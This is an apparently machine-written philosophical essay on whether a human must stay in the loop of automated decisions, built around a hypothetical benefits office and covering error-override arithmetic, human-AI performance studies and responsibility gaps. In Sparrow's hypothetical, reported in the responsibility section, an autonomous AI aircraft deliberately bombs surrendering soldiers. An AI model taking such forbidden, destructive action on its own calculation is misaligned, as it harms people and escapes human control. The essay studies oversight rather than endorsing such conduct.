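# Must a Human Stay in the Loop of Automated Decisions? Moral Reasons and Reassurance

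## What a human in the loop is, and what it might be for

An automated decision is a decision about someone that a machine makes alone, or that a person makes on a machine's recommendation. Banks lend this way and hospitals read scans this way. Some courts use machines to estimate who will reoffend, and some armies use them to pick out likely targets. Lawmakers and the writers of ethics codes have mostly responded by demanding that a human take part, usually called a "human in the loop". There is much less agreement on what the human is for. The human might catch mistakes or be held responsible for them. Some philosophers hold that a verdict on a person ought to come from a person, however accurate the machine. Others suspect that the human's main role is to reassure people.

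Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 claims to settle. A machine reads each claim and recommends "pay" or "refuse", and 400 of its recommendations are wrong. A wrong refusal can leave a claimant without money for rent, and a wrong payment loses the office money. The claimant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The official who checks the machine's work is the reviewer.

### In, on and off the loop

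Whether a machine "decides" anything is disputed. The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, distinguishes two senses of the word. In the narrow sense, to decide is just to select a course of action, as when someone picks a card in a card trick. In the broad sense, it also includes first investigating and weighing the options, which Moor thought a checkers program of the time already did. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, deny that machines decide at all and hold that they execute processes. This dispute matters little for the benefits office, where the important question is who or what has the power to settle a claim. Moor distinguishes that power from the ability to settle a claim well, just as many people might have the ability to be president but only one at a time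 holds the office. An agency can give a machine the power to settle claims, as it can a clerk, whether or not we call what the machine does "deciding".

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes four stages of the process: prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the office, the machine predicts that a claimant's income is over the limit and recommends refusing the claim. A person or a machine then decides, and the payment system carries out the decision. The roles a human can have differ in the stage at which the human enters.

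A reviewer in the loop must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. A reviewer on the loop watches as the machine decides and the letters go out, and can step in. When people are off the loop, they act only before the machine decides, by designing the system and setting its rules and limits, or afterwards, through audits and appeals. These arrangements require quite different amounts of work. At three minutes a claim, a reviewer in the loop needs 500 hours to get through the 10,000 claims.

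Much the same division appears in the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command, those that fire under the supervision of an operator who can override them, and those with a human out of the loop. Human Rights Watch (2013) explained in a briefing paper five months later that both documents also count weapons in the middle category as "fully autonomous" if a human is technically on the loop but supervision is so limited that the human is in effect out of it.

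That qualification applies well beyond weapons. Wood and Rebera list several reasons a person in the loop may lack control. The person may understand the system poorly, be unable to follow all its steps, or be too slow, as any human is in high-frequency trading. The person may also have automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite good reason to doubt it. A benefits reviewer who has three minutes per claim and sees only the word "refuse" on the screen is in the loop but has very little control over the decision.

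The phrase "in the loop" does not make clear what the human does. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces "loop" to the remote control of robots, where information ran from the sensors to a controller, instructions ran back to the motors, and designers could extend the circuit to pass through a human. A decision system usually has no such circuit, since nothing comes back to the machine after a refusal letter goes out. The paper also points to an everyday meaning, in which a friend who keeps you "in the loop" gives you information and normally expects you to do nothing with it. A supervisor who receives a weekly list of refusals is in the loop only in this everyday sense, yet an office could use the same phrase for both that supervisor and a reviewer who can veto decisions.

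### Wiener and Weizenbaum

The complaint that humans are too slow to supervise machines goes back at least to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the belief that people must always be able to intervene in a machine they have built. He argued that even if people can eventually understand everything a machine does, they may take longer to understand it than the machine takes to do it. Their criticism may therefore come long after it could have made any difference.

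Wiener added that the power to stop a machine is not enough, since a person also needs the information to know when to use it. He compared the supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who falls over because he cannot feel the position of his limbs, though his muscles are sound. He also gave the example of a bottle factory owner who programs the factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. The owner had plenty of time to switch the factory off, but he did not know that anything was wrong.

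The benefits office can fail in the same way. Suppose 300 of its 400 errors occur because the machine counts student loans as income. A reviewer who sees these claims one at a time, among thousands of others, may see only ordinary refusals. Wiener's advice for actions too fast and irrevocable to interrupt was to make quite sure beforehand of "the purpose put into the machine". This moves the human's role from the decision to the design of the machine. His objection would give no reason to keep a decision from a machine if supervisors could keep up and had the right information.

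Joseph Weizenbaum meant his objection to hold even then. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had written ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed by how readily its users confided in it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even get some of them right. But in a passage quoted in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), he wrote that computers "ought not be given such tasks" because they would reach their answers "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

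That passage contains two separate arguments. The first is that nobody at present knows how to make a computer wise, so nobody should at present give computers tasks that demand wisdom. In principle, this argument would no longer apply if someone learned how to make one wise. The second is that the machine's bases for its decisions are unacceptable "always and necessarily", which no improvement to the machine would change.

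John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote a hostile review of the book. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) confirmed that tasks computers should not do were "genuinely a main point of the book", and used machine psychotherapy as his example. McCarthy could not see what would be wrong with it if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what was lost in the process. He feared that machine psychotherapy would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects and would spread an image of human beings that would harm the culture. Counting cures would not measure these effects, but they are still effects. Weizenbaum is usually cited for the view that some tasks belong to humans regardless of results, yet part of his case rested on results.

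Moor quoted the same passage three years later and rejected it. Weizenbaum had argued that a computer is an outsider to human concerns because it has never lived a human life. Moor thought this confused lack of information with lack of competence. A visiting physician may treat the members of a community better than any of them could, and a computer that has never had an infection may be very good at choosing drugs for one. Moor held that we should find out how well computers decide by testing them, and that whether to use them depends on whether doing so serves our goals. He applied this even to the human power to override a computer. If computers drove cars with far fewer deaths, and accidents rose sharply whenever passengers took the wheel, there would be a persuasive moral case for preventing passengers from taking control. He would keep from computers only the choice of our basic goals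 and values, and he left humans with a continuing responsibility to ask how competent the machine is and why anyone should use it.

Moor's argument seems to me right as a reply to the claim that computers must decide badly, because Weizenbaum never showed that a machine's grounds have to be bad. It is weaker against someone who thinks it matters who judges, regardless of how well they judge. Moor assumed that choosing a decision maker means choosing an instrument, which is the assumption such a person disputes.

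### Three kinds of value

Wiener's reason for wanting effective human control is instrumental, because it rests on what the human brings about. In the office, a reviewer who turns 100 wrong refusals into payments has instrumental value, and so does one whose presence makes the programmers more careful. Such reasons depend on the facts, so they no longer apply if the reviewer corrects nothing and makes no one more careful.

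A non-instrumental reason for keeping a human in the loop would hold even if doing so did not improve outcomes. One such reason is that treating a claimant with respect may partly consist in having a person consider the case. This is easily confused with the instrumental claim that human reviewers tend to produce respectful treatment, in which case a politely worded machine might do as well. An apology works in a similar way. When I apologise to a friend I have wronged, she may feel better, but the apology is itself my acknowledgement of the wrong. If I had a program send her the same words and never thought about the matter, I would not have apologised. On this view, a claimant whose case no person has considered has missed something, even if the letter is kind and the answer correct. Whether benefit claims are enough like apologies is a hard question, and one can accept the structure of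 the argument but doubt that it applies to them.

Reassurance is the comfort or trust people gain from believing that a human takes part, whether or not the human changes anything. It is a kind of instrumental value rather than a third category, because the human's presence is only a means to peace of mind, even if peace of mind is good in itself. That presence can still help claimants. If a human reviewer raises trust, which experiments would need to test, they may spend the weeks of waiting in less dread and be more willing to hand over documents and report changes in their income.

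Reassurance differs from other instrumental value because it depends entirely on what people believe, even if the belief is false. The office could reassure claimants by printing "a member of staff has reviewed your claim" on 10,000 letters without employing anyone to review the claims. Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that presents a system in the best possible light in this way without disclosing its possible downsides. They advise anyone who sees the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the human has on the decision, and whether there is any evidence of that effect.

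### Davidovic's five purposes

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic raised a similar worry about weapons in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), where she warned of "pretend human control" that crowds out better remedies. One of her examples shows that this can arise without bad faith. Developers test a targeting system together with its operators. When the operators wrongly distrust the machine, the developers change the display or the training until the operators agree with it more often. Accuracy rises, but the operators' agreement means less because the developers have tuned the system to produce it.

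In 2023 Davidovic argued that demands for human control usually fail earlier, because the people who make them do not say what the control is for. She distinguished five purposes, each of which would require a different person in a different place in the benefits office.

The first purpose is safety and precision. For this purpose, the human belongs wherever their involvement reduces errors most, and we can only find out where that is by measuring. If reviewers add errors, this purpose gives a reason to remove them.

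The second purpose is responsibility, which Davidovic separates from accountability, meaning knowledge of why the office decided as it did. A technical explanation might provide that knowledge, but it cannot provide someone to blame, because nobody can meaningfully hold a machine responsible. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) cites Weizenbaum's complaint in 1972 that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", and philosophers now discuss such cases as responsibility gaps. For this purpose, clearly assigning responsibility to someone matters more than the human's exact position in the process. The office could name the official who approved the system for use.

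The third purpose is morality and dignity. In war, most accounts of dignity require a human to be the last link before a killing and, in a meaningful sense, its immediate cause. Davidovic notes that similar reasons might apply to medical decisions and social services. If so, the office would need a person involved at the point where it settles each claim, and an official's earlier approval of the software would not be enough.

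The fourth possible purpose is democratic engagement and consent. Claimants themselves need to understand the process well enough to accept it or object to it, and a conscientious reviewer cannot do this for them. The central question about oversight in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) is whether the person being judged, and not only the caseworker, can still understand, question and reshape the decision.

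The fifth reason is institutional stability, which differs from the others because the appearance of control may be all that matters. Davidovic gives the example of a backup driver in an autonomous car who makes no statistical difference to safety but helps pedestrians trust the car. She leaves open whether this is a good reason, and claims only that an institution that has it should recognize this and design accordingly.

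Other lists are more detailed. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) includes roles for correction, dignity and accountability that closely match Davidovic's, and adds others such as resilience, friction and interface. Most of the additions look like further instrumental reasons. For instance, a reviewer who slows the office down is useful if haste was doing harm. Davidovic's five are enough to show the main difficulty. A demand for a human in the loop can have several purposes, and a reviewer who serves one of them may do nothing for the rest.

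### Four tests

Four thought experiments help to tell the reasons apart. They are working tools, coined for the purpose, and not established terms in the literature.

| Test | Question | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Equal performance | If the machine alone erred no more often and no more gravely, would the reason for a human survive? | 400 errors of the same kinds, with or without a reviewer |
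| Unknown presence | If no one affected ever learned whether a human took part, would the reason survive? | Identical letters, and no way to find out |
| Inactive human | If the human signed but never changed an outcome, would the reason still be served? | 10,000 signatures and no corrections |
| Other place | Could a human who designs, sets limits or hears appeals serve the reason as well? | No reviewer, but officials before and after |

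The equal-performance test rules out only error reduction as a reason for human review. If there are 400 errors either way, nobody can defend 500 hours of review on the ground that it prevents mistakes. One can still defend it on grounds of responsibility or respect, but also of reassurance, so a reason can survive this test without being non-instrumental. Davidovic in effect asks the same question about targeting, namely whether there is a moral reason to have an operator confirm each target when a weapon works as well or better without one. She is not persuaded that there is.

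The test should consider how serious errors are as well as how many there are, because 400 wrong payments are not as bad as 400 people left without rent money. It also needs a way to count errors. Moor distinguished decisions under clear standards, like a bet on a horse, from decisions under fuzzy ones, like a professor's grades, where it may be impossible to tell how many were correct. The standard for whether a claimant's income is under the limit is mostly clear, but the standard for whether she had "good reason" to miss an appointment is fuzzy, and "equal performance" on that question has no plain meaning until someone says what a good decision would be.

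If the people affected never learn that a human is in the loop, as the unknown-presence test supposes, the human's presence can't reassure them. They can still benefit from fewer errors, since a claimant who gets her money can pay the rent whether or not she knows who corrected her file. The human's presence may well still show them respect. If people can be wronged by contempt they never hear about, they can presumably also be respected without knowing it.

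But some reasons that fail this test offer more than comfort. When courts sit in public, people can see who judged and on what grounds, so they can check the judgement, contest it, and have some basis for accepting it when it goes against them. They would lose all this if the judge were hidden. The same goes for a claimant who wants to question the official who refused her. We can separate the cases with a second supposition, that the claimant is told, falsely, that a human decided. The lie would restore any comfort she had lost, but not her ability to hold someone to account, as she would find out when she asked for the official's name.

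The inactive-human test poses the most difficulty for rubber-stamping, which is approving a machine's outputs without exercising judgement on them. A reviewer who signs 10,000 times and alters nothing has corrected no errors, but may still reassure claimants as long as nobody publishes the figures. Whether the reviewer shows claimants respect depends on how they reviewed the files, which the figures do not show. A reviewer who reads every file with care and agrees with the machine each time leaves the same record as one who clicks through inattentively. Anyone who thinks only the careful reviewer gives claimants something must hold that attention matters in itself, apart from any change in the result. Someone who sees no difference between the two probably wanted a reviewer only to improve outcomes.

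The other-place test matters most for an office with a fixed budget. An official who studies the pattern of refusals and discovers the fault with student loans can correct 300 claims by changing one rule, whereas a reviewer in the loop would have to notice the fault 300 times. Some military systems already rely on decisions made in advance. According to Davidovic, the commander of a ship with the Aegis weapon system chooses beforehand how much autonomy the system will have against each type of threat, instead of making every decision. Consulting claimants also does more good before the office buys the machine than after the machine has refused their claims.

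Appeals are a less complete substitute. A human reviews only the cases of claimants who object, which is efficient if those are the claimants with a grievance. But a claimant who does not know she can appeal, or does not suspect that the machine was wrong, never gets a human review.

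## Whether a human reduces errors

The most common reason for putting a human in the loop is to catch the machine's mistakes. Reviewers do catch mistakes, but they also overrule correct outputs, and they have many more chances to do that because a decent machine is right far more often than it is wrong. Review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce.

### The override calculation

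Call the machine's error rate e, the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects s, and the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils f. Per claim, review removes e × s errors on average and adds (1 − e) × f. So it helps only if

e × s > (1 − e) × f

Suppose the reviewer in the benefits office corrects half of the machine's errors and wrongly overrules just 3% of its correct recommendations. Over 10,000 claims, whether this reviewer reduces the total number of errors depends heavily on how accurate the machine is.

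| Machine's error rate | Errors without review | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 270 | 770 |
| 4% | 400 | 200 | 288 | 488 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 297 | 347 |

If the machine errs 10% of the time, human review reduces the number of errors by 230. At 4%, the rate in our office, review increases it by 88. Review breaks even at an error rate of f / (s + f), which is about 5.7% here. The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, so buying a more accurate machine can be enough to make review add more errors than it removes.

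In practice, s and f will change as the machine changes. A better machine may make only subtle errors, which are harder to catch. Reviewers may also come to defer to it, which lowers both s and f. If a reviewer always defers, s and f are both zero, and the office pays for 500 hours of review that changes no decisions.

The office can also choose to review only some claims. Suppose the machine can flag the 1,000 claims where its output is least certain, and these contain 200 of its 400 errors. The error rate in that group is 20%, so the same reviewer corrects 100 errors and makes 24 correct outputs wrong, a net reduction of 76 errors, in 50 hours instead of 500. Reviewing the other 9,000 claims would add 164 errors. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020) proposed a similar arrangement for bail. Its "Handoff Tree" attaches an error rate to each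 prediction and passes the decision to the judge when the uncertainty is too high. This approach works only if the machine's uncertainty estimates roughly match where it makes errors, and it does not catch errors in predictions rated as certain.

### Errors that differ in cost

So far every error has counted the same, though wrong refusals are worse than wrong payments. To account for this, we can subtract the number of errors of each kind that the reviewer adds from the number the reviewer removes, multiply each difference by the cost of one such error, and add the results. Review is worthwhile if the total exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time.

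Suppose 300 of the machine's 400 errors are wrong refusals and 100 are wrong payments. The reviewer corrects half of each kind and, as before, spoils 288 correct outputs. It now matters which way the reviewer leans. A lenient reviewer might add 240 wrong payments and only 48 wrong refusals, which leaves 198 wrong refusals and 290 wrong payments. There are 88 more errors than before, but 102 fewer people have wrongly lost their money. If the office regards a wrong refusal as at least twice as bad as a wrong payment, the review has done more good than harm, leaving aside the reviewer's wages. (The exact threshold is about 1.9 times.)

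A strict reviewer who makes the opposite mistakes leaves 390 wrong refusals and 98 wrong payments. This is worse than no review if wrong refusals are given more than negligible weight. The two reviewers have the same s and the same f, so an audit that only counted errors would not reveal the difference between them.

### Experiments on people and machines

Paul Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed some twenty studies that compared expert judgement with simple statistical formulas in forecasting, for example, whether a prisoner would break parole or a trainee would pass a course. The formulas did as well as the experts or better in nearly all of them. These studies compared experts and formulas working separately, but the office needs to know what happens when a person sees the formula's answer and may overrule it.

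In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked ordinary people online to predict whether defendants would reoffend or miss court, and showed some of them a risk score. People who saw the score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the score alone. In response to the score, they also raised their estimates more for black defendants than for white ones.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The paper measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. The combinations scored 0.64 higher than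 humans alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

The first figure measures the gain from giving a person a machine, but the benefits office already has the machine and is deciding whether to add a person. The second figure is closer to what the office needs, but the better performer was sometimes the human. The relevant comparison comes from the experiments in which the AI was better alone, where combinations did worse than the AI by 0.54. In the experiments where the human was better alone, combinations beat both by 0.46.

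Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with one research team's experiments, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%.

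Out of every 100 hotel reviews, people who saw the AI's answer must have turned at least four of its 73 right answers into wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes. With the birds, they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 wrong answers, or 63%. The AI's error rate was 27% in both tasks, so it cannot explain why people reduced errors with the birds but increased them with the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to trust it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the pattern in their data.

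Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers and barely overlaps with the earlier set. Combinations of humans and AI beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Even so, the pattern is strikingly similar to the one found for earlier systems.

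Results varied very widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular office. Their findings on some remedies also differ. The 2024 analysis found that showing people the AI's explanation made no significant difference, while in 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. They also found better results when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, whereas a reviewer usually redoes the machine's task with its answer in view.

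### Diagnosis and bail

If human review tends to hurt where the machine is much better alone, it seems poorly suited to parts of medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a test of MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of doctors discussing a case. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), the test used 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency department records. Physicians and AI began with limited information and had to ask questions and order tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the hard cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could look things up. On the emergency cases, it scored 80.3%, compared with 46.8% for physicians. Physicians without reference materials correctly diagnosed 22% of the hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic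 System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

These figures compare the machine with a physician, but do not show how well a physician would review its diagnoses. Because the machine was wrong in 16.8% of the hard cases, a reviewer would have to correct its errors at about five times the rate at which they spoiled its correct diagnoses just to break even. Physicians who substituted their own diagnosis whenever they disagreed would fail to do this, since they would end up with their own 36%. But recognising a right diagnosis may be much easier than finding one, and a physician who overruled the machine only on strong evidence might help even if they scored badly alone. EconoTimes also noted that the study included no specialist teams, and that simulated cases do not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft plans a study with a Boston hospital in which patients will interact with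 the system.

In at least one county, the evidence on bail decisions favoured the human. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge must either release an arrested person on a signature or demand cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and roughly eight facts about criminal history to estimate whether the person will miss court or commit a new crime. A fixed formula turns these estimates into a recommendation, which the judge saw in randomly selected cases.

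In trials like this, if the judge demands cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released on a signature, or say directly whether the demand was a mistake. Random assignment still allowed the researchers to estimate how much the recommendation changed the judge's error rate and to put limits on how well the tool would have done alone, but they could not calculate the exact error rate of either the judge or the tool.

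The judge departed from the tool's recommendation in about 30% of 943 cases without seeing it, and in about 25% of 948 cases after seeing it. Seeing the recommendation did not change the judge's error rate. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mostly because it would have imposed cash bail on people who would have caused no trouble. Keeping the judge in the loop therefore reduced errors compared with letting the tool decide.

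Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a large language model would also have done worse than the judge, but models have improved so much since 2024 that this is weak evidence about current ones. The tool's lack of effect seems more typical. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviewed the research on risk assessment in criminal courts and concluded that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

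### The best case for the human

Meehl himself gave the standard example of what a formula can miss. A formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula. A reviewer in the benefits office may similarly notice a hospital letter that the machine never received. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes another diagnosis study, published in *Science* in April 2026, in which OpenAI's o1 model gave the correct diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67% of early emergency cases. But the model worked from text alone, whereas clinicians also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues. The researchers stressed this limitation, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better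 than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

This argument supports a reviewer only if they have information the machine lacked and time to use it. Reviewers may also mistake irrelevant details for broken legs, since any file contains some detail that the formula ignored and most such details do not matter. A reviewer who treats each of them as an exception will have a high f.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) gives a good real example of reviewers using information well. It examines a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20 for risk. A technical glitch fed the tool wrong inputs, often zeros where a family had a history, so some cases got the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated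 the scores and checked how the workers had responded.

Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose real score was higher, and only around 30% of the rest. The workers could not see the real scores, so they must have used other information to recognize that these children were at greater risk. The visits supported their judgment, since social workers opened a case for the family in more than half of the investigations in this range where the real score was higher, compared with 15% of the others.

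The results were weaker where the tool had overstated the risk. Cases with the highest scores were labelled "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Workers and supervisors overrode the label in 34% of these cases, and in 43% of those where the label was wrong. They did better than chance, but must also have overridden a fair number of correct labels. Some of those overrides may have been sensible, because the county expected workers to consider more than the score.

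De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the workers did so well, but offer some likely reasons. The workers heard the calls and could look up the family records directly, so they often had the correct version of the data the glitch had corrupted. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. An office that shows its reviewers only a score, or hires reviewers who have never decided a claim without a tool, cannot expect the same results. The glitch also produced errors that anyone with the right records could spot. If a tool has the right inputs but weighs them badly, the records may not help a reviewer much.

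A second argument for a reviewer is that a machine trained on last year's claims may go badly wrong in new situations, such as when Parliament changes the rules or a flood closes half the job centres in a region. A person can see at once that nobody should lose benefits for missing an appointment at a flooded job centre. In such situations the machine's error rate might be 30%, and the reviewer who used to do harm would become very useful.

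A single system can also repeat the same error in every claim and every branch. If 50 officials settle the claims instead, one may wrongly count student loans as income while the others do not, and the inconsistency may reveal the mistake. This is a serious disadvantage of machines, but it supports having an official look for patterns more than it supports having one review claims one at a time. The Allegheny workers compensated for many of the wrong scores, yet apparently did not discover the glitch that caused them.

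### Review as insurance

The strengths just described suggest a more general defence of keeping a human reviewer. The reviewer may add a few errors in ordinary times, but nobody has measured every way the machine can fail. On this view, it is prudent to accept those errors so that someone is there when it does.

The office can work out how often hidden faults must occur for review to reduce errors overall. In an ordinary batch of 10,000 claims, with a 4% error rate, the reviewer adds a net 88 errors. Suppose a hidden fault occasionally raises the error rate to 30%. The machine then makes 3,000 errors. The reviewer corrects 1,500 of them but spoils 210 correct outputs, so review prevents a net 1,290 errors. Review therefore reduces total errors if such a fault affects more than about one batch in 16. If the fault produces more serious errors than usual, review is worthwhile even when faults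 are less frequent than that.

This assumes that the reviewer still corrects half the errors when the fault arrives. A reviewer who has watched the machine be right for two years may have stopped looking closely. If s has fallen to 5%, they catch only 150 of the 3,000 errors, and if they still spoil 3% of correct outputs, they make things slightly worse even during the fault. The office has then kept human review for years as insurance, but the review doesn't protect it when the machine fails. Regular audits of random samples might be a better use of its money, as might staff who keep settling some claims without the machine and can take over if it fails.

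I think the insurance argument is still the strongest where a machine is new or its surroundings are changing fast. But it is easy to abuse, because someone can always appeal to a failure nobody has measured yet. It becomes more credible when its defenders say what sort of failure they fear and why a reviewer would notice it.

### If the machine did as well alone

Error reduction fails the equal-performance test, and so does the insurance argument. A machine could match the human reviewer in every trial and still fail in some unforeseen way, but then it would not perform as well as the reviewer, and the trials would have missed the difference. If it performed equally well in rare cases too, keeping the reviewer would provide no insurance.

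The legal scholar Aziz Huq reached a similar view in a 2020 article on whether people have a right to a human decision. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq held that human accuracy can support such a right only in a limited and contingent way. He argued that when a tool is flawed, people are due a better machine decision rather than "a reliably unreliable human one".

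That seems right as a long-term aim, but a claimant whose case comes up this week cannot wait for a better machine. If the current machine errs in 10% of cases and a reviewer would reduce that to 7.7%, the office has a good reason to employ the reviewer until it can fix the machine. It has to measure again after the fix, because if the machine's error rate has fallen to 4%, the same reviewer would add more errors than they correct. It also has to measure again whenever the rules change, because the machine's error rate may have risen.

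## Who is responsible when a machine decides

Even a machine that makes fewer mistakes than any human reviewer will sometimes refuse a claim that the office should have paid. If the claimant loses her flat as a result, the machine's low error rate does little to help her. She may want someone to blame, an explanation, or compensation. If a clerk refused her claim, she could start with the clerk. Many people want a human in the loop so that claimants still have someone to turn to when a machine does the work.

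### Matthias and the responsibility gap

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias thought that we know well enough how to assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The manual tells operators how a machine will behave, and those who use it as instructed accept responsibility for the results. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects that of a candle. Machines that go on learning after they leave the factory do not fit this scheme, because no manual can list what they will do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

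1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over what happens.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or sufficiently control what it does once it has learned from its surroundings.
3. So they are not responsible for what it then does.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. So no one is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

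Matthias spent most of his effort on the second premise. One of his examples is an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. It has to make some errors to learn, so its maker cannot remove them all beforehand. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted this particular wait. Matthias did not think statistics helped, since knowing that 97% of elevators perform well does not guarantee that this one will. He assumed the fourth premise without arguing for it.

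He did not want people to stop using learning machines, and thought it unrealistic to expect them to. He wanted a legal and moral response to the gap that did not hold people responsible for things they could not control.

### Sparrow's robot war crime

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons and drew a stronger conclusion. He imagined an uncrewed aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asked who should face one when the machine made the decision.

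A weapon's programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army took on that risk. And if the weapon learns from experience and really makes its own choices, blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Commanding officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target, and Sparrow accepted this for existing weapons. But he argued that the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to hold an officer responsible for what it hits.

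The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argued that we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment must make the wrongdoer suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but it is hard to imagine the robot suffering in a way that would matter to a victim's family. A robot that could suffer in that way would be a moral person, so there would be little point in sending it into battle to spare a soldier.

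Sparrow added the premise that those who fight a war justly must make sure someone can be responsible for the deaths they cause, because otherwise they treat their enemies "like vermin". On this view, it is wrong to use a fully autonomous weapon if no one is responsible for what it does.

The step about the officer is the most doubtful. Sparrow needs the weapon's autonomy to be more than unpredictability, because an officer who uses a merely unpredictable weapon is still responsible, as with inaccurate artillery. The autonomy must also fall short of full moral agency, or the machine would be responsible. His model is the child soldier, who makes real choices that the commander does not control but is too young to answer for them. It is unclear whether any machine is like this, and Sparrow wrote that the sense in which such a weapon "could" attack the wrong target must remain "somewhat mysterious".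 A program that compares incomes with a limit does not seem to make real choices at all.

### What can go missing

Gaps in responsibility can also arise without that kind of autonomy. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that they can occur with machines that do not learn, and even in bureaucracies without machines, when many people contribute to a decision and none of them understands all of it. The paper also argues that Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with only one kind of responsibility, and it distinguishes four.

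Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing. A crash may involve a driver, a carmaker, two software companies, thousands of other drivers who supplied data, and several regulators. Each can truthfully say that they could not have foreseen it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can always escape culpability with this excuse have less incentive to be careful.

Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people, whether or not anyone did wrong. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to give a patient the reasons for the diagnosis, even if she did nothing wrong.

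Public accountability is the duty of officials to justify their conduct to a forum, such as a parliament or a court, that can question them and impose consequences. A gap in public accountability is the most obvious danger for a benefits office. Software has moved much of the discretion in such offices from case managers to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies that the public cannot question. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), in which contractors who ran welfare systems for some US states could not or would not say why the systems had failed.

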